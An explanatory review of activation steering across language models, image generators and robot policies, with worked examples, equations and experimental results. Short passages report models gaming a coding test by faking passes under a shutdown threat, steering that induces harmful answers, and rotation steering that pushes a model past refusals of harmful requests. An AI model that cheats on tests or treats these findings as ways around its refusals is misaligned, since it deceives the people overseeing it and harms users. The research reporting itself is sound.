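# Limits of activation steering for agents that output continuous actions

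## What is activation steering, and how do robot policies produce movement?

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. It leaves the network's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Researchers developed the technique on language models, for example to make their tone more cheerful or reduce refusals, and have also tried it on robots since 2025.

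A language model picks each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a robot arm needs continuous actions, which are quantities that can take any value within a range, such as the distance its hand should travel in the next fraction of a second. Each movement also changes what the robot's cameras record next, so a small error can grow. Methods of editing a network that work on text may therefore not work for slowing a robot down or keeping its hand low.

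A policy is a network that maps observations to actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and output robot actions. Companies already use some of them for paid work. The warehouse-robot company Nomagic runs one for a Swiss online retailer and uses older software to catch its errors (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). Another company packs customer orders with Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model, and people step in when it fails (Physical Intelligence, 2026). In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlling the arms and hands of a humanoid robot, had achieved 96% success at picking and packing in a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark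 for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*).

### Activations and linear steering

Nearly all these networks are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces (fragments of words, patches of an image), gives each piece a position, and passes them all through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026).

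Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, so each position carries a running total from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream and usually intervene there, because anything they add at one layer reaches all later layers.

Linear steering, the standard method, adds a fixed direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the network computed, v is the direction, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation the next layer receives. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks encode concepts such as sentiment or refusal as directions in activation space. If they do, moving an activation along a concept's direction should strengthen that concept, and moving it the opposite way should weaken it.

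To find v, researchers usually compare two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that does not. They run both through the network, average the activations of each set at the chosen layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation of the target set) − (mean activation of the source set)

This is the difference-in-means method as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) define it in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the approach to a 2023 method that took the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later methods averaged over many examples, which gave more robust directions.

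Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and someone records (1, 2) and (1, 4) at two moments when a robot arm moves slowly, and (3, 1) and (5, 3) at two moments when it moves fast. The slow mean is (1, 3) and the fast mean is (4, 2), so v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). Later the arm is moving slowly again, with h = (1, 2). A strength of α = 1 gives h′ = (4, 1), which is near the fast recordings. A strength of 0.5 gives (2.5, 1.5), which is part of the way there, and −1 gives (−2, 3), a push towards slowness. At α = 4 the result is (13, −2), which is unlike anything the network produced on its own, and training did not prepare the later layers to handle it.

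The method adds the same shift to every activation, so it takes little compute. A fixed shift can align the averages of two sets of activations, but it cannot change the shape of either set.

Steering also requires choosing where to intervene. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes computing one candidate vector for each layer and token position, then selecting among them. In an experiment on language models, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took the vector at layer 40, which left half the network to process the edited activations, and added it at every token position. The experiment used half of the 100 test items to compute the vector and the other half to test it, with a run at α = 0 as the control. Steering involves no retraining, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it usually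 takes less data than fine-tuning.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a property from activations. In the example above, "fast if the first number exceeds 2" would be a good probe for speed. Grant and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict each component of a robot's action from its activations, then removed the direction that a regression had found and checked whether this also removed the predictive information. A linear probe also offers an alternative to subtracting means to get v, because researchers can use the direction along which the probe's output increases. But an accurate probe only shows that the activations contain the information. Testing whether the network uses that direction to choose its movements requires editing the activations during a run.

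A single number in an activation seldom means much, because networks tend to spread each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It represents an activation as a few active features out of many, then reconstructs the activation from them. Grant and colleagues gave their SAEs four or eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, and allowed only 64 to be active at once. For π0.5, another Physical Intelligence model, they list activations of 1,024 numbers, which gives 4,096 or 8,192 features. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent, so the researchers interpreted them afterwards by comparing tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't and picking out the features that differed strongly and were often active. To steer with an SAE, one changes a feature's value and replaces the original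 activation with the reconstruction. The reconstruction is never exact, so this replacement disturbs the network slightly even when no feature is changed.

### What a steering strength measures

Papers report steering strengths as plain numbers that can't be compared across methods. A strength of 1 leaves an activation unchanged in some methods and replaces it completely in others.

In linear steering, the strength α multiplies a vector v, so its effect depends on the length of v. The direction (3, −1) has length √10, so α = 1 moves the activation by about 3.16. Many researchers first divide v by its length, so that α = 1 moves the activation by 1. If a paper gives the length of v, readers can convert a raw strength to this unit-length scale by multiplying it by that length, as Abdullaev and colleagues note. Even on the same scale, a strength of 50 may be a very large change at a layer where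 activations are short and a small one where they are long. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) plotted shifts of 2, 50 and 300 along a unit-length direction in a single robot policy.

With an SAE, steering strength is often a factor that multiplies a feature's activation. A factor of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it, and 3 triples it. The size of the edit is proportional to the feature's original activation, so an inactive feature stays inactive whatever the factor.

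Another way to steer a model is to override its neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers inside a layer, and it sets how much of a particular fixed vector the layer adds to the residual stream. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) set chosen neurons to fixed values, from 2 to 20 in their simulations, regardless of the input. Overriding a neuron to 10 adds 8.5 times its vector if its value was 1.5, but subtracts twice its vector if its value was 12. Because the effect depends on the neuron's original value, no override value leaves the model unchanged for every input.

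Strength can also interpolate between two states. Khayatan and colleagues compute a target activation t for each activation they steer, and mix the two:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αt

At α = 0 the activation h is unchanged, and at α = 1 the target t replaces it entirely. With h = (1, 2), t = (5, 3) and α = 0.5, the result is (3, 2.5). The direction of the change depends on the starting value of h, and α has a natural upper limit of 1, above which the result overshoots the target. The default α is 0.5.

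### How policies turn observations into actions

The backbone of a VLA is the vision-language network that processes images and text. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet. In some VLAs the backbone also produces the movements, while others have a separate network, called an action expert, that turns the backbone's output into movements. In both designs, an action is a short list of numbers that specify how far the hand should move along each of three axes, how it should rotate, and whether the gripper should open or close.

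Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. In Khayatan and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 predicted ten actions at a time, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, predicted a new chunk at every timestep. The longer a policy acts on one chunk, the longer it moves without using new camera input.

Policies differ most in how they produce the numbers that specify an action. One approach treats movement as text. Developers reassign rarely used entries in the backbone's vocabulary as action tokens, and the network picks among these as it would pick words. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, emits seven tokens per action: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 bins that divide that quantity's range, so the output is strictly discrete, though fine-grained. If the range ran from −1 to 1, each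 bin would be about 0.008 wide.

Direct regression outputs the action's numbers directly instead of choosing them from a list. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, works this way and is trained to minimise the absolute difference between its predicted action and the one in a human demonstration. Because the output is not divided into bins, even a tiny change inside the network can produce a tiny change in the action. However, regression gives only one answer per observation. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a compromise between them runs into the obstacle.

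Diffusion deals with that by starting with a sequence of random numbers in place of the actions. In Diffusion Policy, published in 2023, a network estimates which part of those numbers is noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a usable sequence of actions remains. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so the robot may go left one time and right another.

Flow matching, the method of π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, also refines noise into actions, but by a simpler rule. During training the network gets mixtures of noise and real actions, and learns which way to move to get from the noise to the action. When the robot runs, the policy applies this update M times:

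a(m+1) = a(m) + (1/M) · f(a(m), m, context)

The starting point a(0) is random noise. The function f is the action expert. Its inputs are the partly refined actions a(m), the step number m, and the context, which is the backbone's output for the current images and instruction. It returns the direction and speed at which the actions should change. Dividing by M spreads the full change over M steps. After the last step, the software converts a(M) to the robot's units to produce the action chunk.

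Suppose the action is a single number, M = 4, and the starting noise is −0.8. At each step, a quarter of the expert's output is added to the current value. The expert first returns 1.6, which moves the value by 0.4 to −0.4. It then returns 1.2 twice, which moves the value to −0.1 and then 0.2, and finally 0.8, which gives an action of 0.4. Only the starting value is random, so the same start and context always lead to the same movement.

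The context does not depend on the refinement step m, so the backbone needs to run only once per chunk, while the action expert runs M times. A steering edit in the backbone therefore changes the context for every step. Inside the action expert, each activation belongs to a layer, a position and a refinement step, so an experimenter also has to decide which steps to edit. Editing one step changes the input to the next.

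Despite their similar names, π0-FAST, the variant of π0 that Häon and colleagues ran on a real robot arm, emits discrete tokens, while the original π0 uses flow matching. The table gives the formats and sizes of the VLAs that recur in steering and interpretability experiments, mostly from Grant and colleagues, who also studied X-VLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

| Policy | Parameters | How it outputs actions | Separate action expert |
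|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | discrete tokens | no |
| π0-FAST | 3 billion | discrete tokens | no |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | direct regression | no |
| X-VLA | about 1 billion | flow matching | no |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | flow matching | yes |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | flow matching | yes |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | diffusion and flow matching | yes |

### Closed loops, rollouts and LIBERO

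A robot policy works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. If a steering edit makes the hand stop a centimetre short of a cup, the next image shows the gap, and a good policy closes it. But if that image looks unlike anything in the training data, the next action may be worse, and the errors can grow. Policies can be brittle in this way even without steering. Grant and colleagues cite robustness tests in which success fell from 97% to zero after position shifts of 0.2 units.

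For this reason, researchers learn little about a steered policy by comparing its predicted actions with correct ones on stored images, and they have to run it instead. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to success or failure, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Changes in the success rate are best given in percentage points, so a fall from 96% to 90% is a fall of six points.

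Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites of ten tasks each. Every task in LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial involves picking something up and placing it somewhere. LIBERO-Goal is more varied and includes pushing objects and operating a stove. LIBERO-10, which some papers call LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks. Each task comes with 50 starting arrangements of the objects, so a full pass through a suite takes 500 rollouts. The simulator automatically checks whether each rollout succeeded.

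Many steering experiments run far fewer than 500 rollouts. Häon and colleagues ran 100 for each simulated setting, ten on each of ten tasks. If a policy's true success rate is 90%, its score in most samples of 100 will fall within about six points of that rate, compared with less than three points for samples of 500. A small drop in a small experiment may therefore be due to chance.

Task success alone does not show that steering works, because an edit too weak to do anything also leaves success unchanged. An experiment must also measure the behaviour that steering is meant to change, such as the average speed of the robot's hand. The usable range is the set of steering strengths that measurably change this behaviour while keeping task success close to its unsteered level. A given method may have no usable range. For example, the weakest edit that changes the hand's speed may already be strong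 enough to make the robot drop a cup it is carrying.

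## How well does steering work on text and image generators?

Steering can change a language model's tone, topic or tendency to refuse requests, but often only over a limited range of strengths. Weaker edits have little effect, and stronger ones make the text incoherent. Steering on text models is a useful baseline for judging steering on robots, but it also needs careful tuning.

### How text changes as strength rises

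In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) steered language models away from toxic text. Their method fits a separate line, ωa + β, for each number a in an activation, mapping the values a takes in toxic examples onto those it takes in non-toxic ones. The strength λ interpolates between the original value, at 0, and the mapped value, at 1.

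Unlike a fixed shift, the line can change the spread of the values as well as their average. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The line is then 0.5a + 4. It turns a value of 4 into 6, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic average. A fixed shift would add 3, the difference between the averages, and give 7. That is four standard deviations above the non-toxic average, a value the network would rarely produce by itself.

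At the right strength, steering can change a language model's behavior with little loss of general knowledge. At a strength of λ = 1, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, fell from 4.17% to 0.56%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. Toxicity in the larger Llama3-8B fell from 5.80% to 1.35%, and its MMLU score dropped by less than a point. The same method raised Llama's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 25.5% to 33.2%.

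Rodríguez and colleagues also steered Gemma to write about chosen concepts, this time at a range of strengths (λ). At λ ≈ 1, 87% of the sentences contained the concept. At higher strengths, perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) rose quickly, and fewer sentences contained the concept. Two other steering methods worked best on the same task at strengths of about 2.5 and 5.

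Harmful behaviour can rise and fall in the same way. Cao, Lou and colleagues (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) took the average difference in activations between Qwen3.5-27B and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, and added multiples of it to the original model's activations. At a strength of 3, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned copy did. As the strength increased, coherent harmful answers became more common, then rarer as the text degenerated.

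*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested steering prose between calm and storm, at strengths from 5% to 50% of the activation's length. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence was also falling there. The experimenters kept eight of the 224 combinations of layer and strength as candidates.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of these curves. They study difference-in-means steering in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, is approximately:

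ΔCE(α) ≈ ½Vα²

Each word gets a score for how much likelier it is in contexts that show the concept than in contexts that don't. V is the variance of that score among the model's possible next words, averaged over contexts. At small strengths, the damage grows with the square of α, so halving α cuts the damage to a quarter, but any strength does some damage. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. A usable range of strengths exists if that probability rises appreciably before the damage does.

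At very large steering strengths, the output instead stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale their activations before using them, so a huge steering vector overwhelms everything else. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at α = 200, "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" were among the most likely next words. In all eleven models they tested, including multimodal ones, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off.

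### Steering compared with prompting

Often a user can get the same result by asking for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for each model and layer. A judge model rated every response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

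score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half the instructions, and tested it on the other half. Even with this tuning, difference-in-means steering averaged 0.239 and SAE steering 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting. As the strength increased, the instruction rating fell steadily for every steering method.

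Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, responded with a method called FLAS, which replaces the fixed direction with a trained network v:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) · v(h(k), kT/N, c)

Here c is a written description of the concept, N is the number of steps (three by default), and T is the steering strength. The update has the same form as the one π0.5 uses to refine noise into actions, but it moves an activation instead. Its direction can change at each step and differ between words. The table gives scores for interventions at layer 20, on concepts from the trained methods' training data.

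| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

On new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the smaller model, but only 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger one. That lead of 0.022 is slight, given that the 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's score extends about 0.05 either way. FLAS stayed stable for T between 0.5 and 4, while three older methods collapsed at high strengths. But it is far more complex than subtracting two averages, since it requires a network of 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, trained on 16,000 concepts.

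Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because the labels on its features were poor. They matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting. The result applies only to concepts that have a good feature, and the concept a user wants may not have one. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and think it is better suited to research than to products.

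Steering sometimes outperforms prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares the two on seven types of question. Steering scored above 0.9 for matching the requested type on four of them and between about 0.6 and 0.7 on the other three. Prompting did fairly well on two types and worse than steering on the other five. Fluency again fell at high steering strengths. Such comparisons depend on the strength at which each method is applied, so *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) first searches for the strength at which every method produces equally coherent text, then compares their effects.

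### Does the same vector work on every prompt?

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the steering strength α at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so no single α is best for every prompt. Steering can also be easier in one direction than the other, as in the *Typhoon* experiment, where the model moved easily from calm prose to stormy prose but was harder to move back.

The same vector may even have opposite effects in two similar situations, but the evidence is weak. It comes from *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent researcher's post that LessWrong's automated filter rejected. The researcher gave Gemma-2-2B an impossible coding task, a threat of shutdown and a way to cheat, and ran each condition 50 times. When the model could cheat by setting a variable that faked a passed test, steering towards "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44%. When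 it could copy the answer from a file, the same steering lowered cheating from 46% to 8%. Two judge models agreed only moderately on which responses counted as cheating, but both changes are large.

One approach is to steer less on unfamiliar prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens the edit when a prompt's activation looks unlike the examples used to build the steering vector, and turns it off when the mismatch is larger than in any reference case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares uniform steering with two targeted variants on Qwen3.6-27B. Stronger uniform steering made the output less coherent, while the targeted variants disturbed the activations much less.

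### Three proposed repairs

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations instead of adding to them. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, which changes the effect of a fixed addition, whereas an angle means the same thing at any length. The method picks a plane that contains the behaviour's direction, with perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂, and splits the activation into a part p inside the plane and a part q outside it. It then turns p to a chosen angle θ:

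h′ = q + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

If an activation is h = (3, 4, 12) and the plane of rotation is the first two coordinates, the part of h in the plane has length 5. Rotating that part to 90° gives (0, 5, 12), and the whole activation keeps its length of 13. Adding 5 to the second coordinate instead would give (3, 9, 12), which has a length of about 15.3. Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B for a hoax website at different rotation angles. The model refused at 20°, offered only a description at 100°, complied at 200° and suggested a responsible website at 300°.

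Keeping the length fixed does not prevent side effects, because features overlap and a turn towards one can disturb others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the new activation x that minimises a penalty:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

Both h and the target direction d have length 1, and the method restores the original length afterwards. α is the required cosine similarity between the new activation and d. The matrix Σ has larger weights for directions that are heavily used in ordinary activations. Movement along a direction with weight 9 is penalized nine times as much as the same movement along a direction with weight 1. On Qwen2.5-14B, higher penalties correlated with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations below −0.9.

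The method was tested by steering models into answering harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, plain addition lowered performance by 10–20% and succeeded 30–40% of the time, while Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. The new method improved on both. However, it was little better than a simpler method that rotates each activation straight towards d. Averaged over all steering strengths on Llama-3.2-3B, success was 54.8% with the new method and 52.7% with the simpler one, and accuracy was 60.4% and 60.1%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method scored slightly lower on both measures. Most of the benefit seems to come from rotating towards the target, and Σ seems to add little.

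*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between the target and source averages at layer k as an error e(k). It shows that standard steering is what control engineers call a proportional controller, which applies a correction of K·e(k) with a fixed gain K. The paper proves that if a constant disturbance w keeps pushing activations off target, the error settles at a nonzero value proportional to w.

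A system with one number shows why. Let e(k+1) = (1 − K)e(k) + w. The error stops changing when e = w/K, so with K = 0.5 and w = 0.2 it settles at 0.4. A gain of 1 halves that to 0.2. Above 1 the system starts to overshoot, and above 2 the swings grow without limit. A fixed gain thus has a usable range of its own. The proposed repair, PID steering, adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i Σ e(j) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1))

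The integral term in PID steering sums the error over the layers so far. It keeps growing while any error remains, which removes the offset that proportional steering leaves. The derivative term damps the overshoot that the integral term causes. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B and on an untrained 150-layer network, proportional steering levelled off with an error remaining, while PID steering brought the error close to zero.

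The feedback here runs across the layers of a network, not over time. The index k counts layers, and e(k) is an average over stored prompts. The controller never measures the effect of an output, so it solves a different problem from a robot controller that corrects the speed of a hand after measuring its motion.

### Image generators

Like many robot policies, image diffusion models produce continuous output by refining noise. But the image a model generates does not affect its later inputs, whereas a robot's actions do. If denoising alone made steering fragile, steering should also be fragile in image models.

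Rodríguez and colleagues applied the same method to SDXL and to FLUX, a transformer that, like π0.5, uses flow matching. They fitted it on 2,048 image captions, with and without added words for a style such as watercolour or cyberpunk, and tested it on 512 others. At λ = 1 on SDXL, the share of images in the requested style rose from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt, as measured by CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text.

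Some methods still worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The older method that needed a strength of 5 on text did best at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, where it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content. To remove an unwanted object, such as a pink elephant, it needed an edit so strong that the rest of the picture lost its meaning. The transport method removed such objects with less damage.

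Later work on FLUX-type models finds the same trade-off. In *SHIFT* (2026), stronger steering against nudity removed more of it but worsened image quality across 5,000 ordinary prompts. Editing the output of whole residual blocks did much less harm than editing attention. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares edits in different parts of the model using FID, which measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set. In one variant of its method, edits in the text encoder, which supplies the image network's instructions, did the least damage, with an FID of 1.44. Within the image network, FID was 6.36 for edits in the blocks that process text and image in separate streams and 11.89 for edits in the blocks that merge them. Replacing activations at high strength increased FID sharply.

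These results make it unlikely that denoising alone prevents strong steering. They don't show that denoising is harmless in a robot, because these tests tolerate more error than a robot task does. A watercolour cat that is 80% similar to the original prompt counts as a success, but a robot hand that follows roughly the right path may miss the handle. The SDXL and FLUX versions in the style experiment also needed only about four refinement steps, so they provide little evidence about errors that build up over many steps.

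### Text, images and movement compared

| | Text | Images | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small error | a less suitable word | a slightly wrong texture or shape | a hand a centimetre off course |
| Can later steps repair it? | the model can correct itself in the next sentence, but the word stays | later refinement steps can redraw it | the next camera image may reveal it, but a dropped cup stays dropped |
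| Usual measures of failure | perplexity, judges' ratings, test accuracy | FID, CLIP similarity | share of rollouts that complete the task |

Each word a text model writes becomes part of its input. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method that relies on this by steering only the first few tokens and letting them influence the rest. A robot's actions also affect its later inputs, but they do so through objects that slip, fall and block one another, whereas a reader can ignore a clumsy phrase.

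The way researchers measure failure also makes the usable range on text look wider. A judge can give partial credit for a response that wanders, whereas a robot simulator usually records only success or failure. Some text tasks are nearly as strict, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with one correct answer each. In the collateral-damage experiments, the new method's gain in accuracy over simple rotation was largest on GSM8K for all four models, although the gains there were only 0.3 to 2.3 points. This fits the idea that small disturbances matter more when one wrong step spoils the result.

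Text generators can therefore have a narrow range of usable steering strengths too. Gemma2-2B's text deteriorated quickly above the strength that worked best. When steering fails on a robot but works on an image generator, the cause may be the closed loop or only a stricter test. Comparing robots with image generators cannot separate these explanations, because robot tasks usually involve both a closed loop and a stricter test.

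## What has steering been shown to change in robots?

Researchers have used steering to change how high and how fast robot arms move, where they grip an object and which object they pick up. They have also made a navigating robot reason more often before it acts. Most of these experiments measured the intended change more carefully than the effect on task success, so they provide more evidence about whether steering can change a robot's behavior than about how strong the steering can be before task performance suffers.

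### Speed and height

Häon and colleagues looked for neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST whose effects they could describe in words. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, which they call its value vector, to the residual stream. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors.

The researchers first worked out what the value vectors represented. At the end of a run, the network converts its last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A value vector has as many numbers as that activation, so the researchers could convert it the same way and list its highest-scoring tokens. For several vectors in OpenVLA, the top five were all spellings of "up". For one vector in π0, the top tokens included "tough", "strength" and "strong". The researchers counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. In random samples of ten vectors per layer, such patterns were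 about as common in the robot policy as in the vision-language model it started from. The policy had kept many of that model's concepts, even though its training rewarded only action tokens.

Next, they grouped neurons by meaning. For some experiments, they picked the neurons by hand. For others, they represented each value vector as a weighted average of its top five tokens' embeddings, clustered similar vectors, and chose the cluster closest to a word such as "up".

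Finally, they overrode the neurons in the chosen group S with a fixed value α. This changes the layer's output by:

Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ) · wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

Here fᵢ is the original value of neuron i, and wᵢ is its value vector.

In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long with groups of 10 or 20 neurons and six override values. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one effect was negligible. Because the 27.73% figure compares two steered policies, it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

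The effect also depended on where the neurons were in the network. Steering "up" neurons from the first half moved the hand by an average of 0.007 along the measured axis, compared with 0.086 for neurons from the second half and 0.098 for neurons from the whole network.

The experiments on a real arm, a UR5, used π0-FAST. The policy couldn't do the tasks without further training, so the researchers fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations. In 75 of these, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it at a low, medium or high height. In another 120, it put a toy seal on a plate at one of three speeds. The written instructions didn't specify height or speed. Because the policy had been trained on every variant, steering only had to select among movements it had already learned.

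For each concept, the researchers set six neurons to 10. Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but the "high" neurons barely changed the height. Six randomly chosen neurons also made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Similarly, the "slow" neurons slowed the movement, but the "fast" neurons had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's default movement may already count as high and fast.

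In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, while the software computed the steered ones for comparison. The test shows that steering shortened the next planned movement in situations the unsteered robot had reached, but it does not show what would happen once slower movements changed the camera images.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested height in a closed loop, using a method that edits an activation only when it needs to. They train a linear probe to predict a quantity ζ, such as the height of a lift, from an activation h:

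ζ = Wᵀh + b

They then choose limits for ζ and make the smallest edit u that brings the probe's reading within them:

u = (ζ_max − ζ) · W/‖W‖² if ζ is too high

u = (ζ_min − ζ) · W/‖W‖² if ζ is too low

u = 0 otherwise

Suppose W = (3, 4), b = 0 and the upper limit is 5. The activation h = (2, 1) gives a reading of 10, which is 5 too high. The edit is −5 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the new activation, (1.4, 0.2), gives a reading of exactly 5. An activation with a reading of 4 stays as it is. A fixed shift would have lowered both readings by the same amount. The edit guarantees only the probe's reading, and the robot may still move differently from what that reading predicts.

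To check whether the probe's direction affects movement, the researchers first added multiples of W to one layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST. Over 50 LIBERO episodes, larger multiples generally produced larger average changes in the commanded vertical movement. The effect was weaker in later layers, perhaps because activations there have larger norms.

In a further experiment, π0.5 had to lift objects by either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying them in LIBERO-Spatial. Across 100 rollouts per method, probe-based steering kept the robot within the limits far more often, and task success stayed high. The limits applied only during carrying, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy would still work under the same limits while reaching for an object or releasing it.

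The same experiment is also an independent test of Häon and colleagues' method. Overriding value-vector neurons kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20 cm. Steering again worked only for lowering, but this time the policy's default behavior probably doesn't explain why. The researchers also tried drawing up to 100 action chunks from the unsteered policy at each replanning step and executing one that met the limit, if any did. This satisfied either limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts, so the unsteered policy seldom lifted objects that high or that low.

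A limit on height can also be enforced more simply than by steering, through clipping, in which ordinary software changes any commanded movement that would break the limit. Clipping performed well when Buurmeijer and colleagues tried it. The lower limit needed a margin of 4 cm so that the correction started early enough, while the upper limit needed no tuning. Steering adds about 1% to the time needed to compute an action, compared with 583% for drawing 100 chunks, but clipping also takes little computation and acts directly on height.

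### Grips, objects and stages of a task

Steering is more useful for choices like picking up a mug by its handle, where a clipping rule is harder to write because a good grip depends on where the handle is. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested four such choices with π0.5, one in simulation with 100 rollouts and three on a real arm with 50 rollouts per method. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice.

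| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Prompting | Value vectors | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the strongest results on real hardware. The robot picked up the mug in every rollout with every method, so improving the grip did not reduce grasp success. However, 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and a robot that put a fork in a blender even 5% of the time would be dangerous. The researchers checked only that the robot handled the object it had chosen, not that it finished the blender or oven task. They also fitted the probes to rollouts of the unsteered policy on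 the same tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether a probe fitted in one kitchen would work in another.

The value-vector results vary widely. The method came close to the best score for the bowls but reduced the preference for the bottle's base from 28% without steering to 3%. Häon and colleagues had warned of such failures. They found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, and that a cluster may mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

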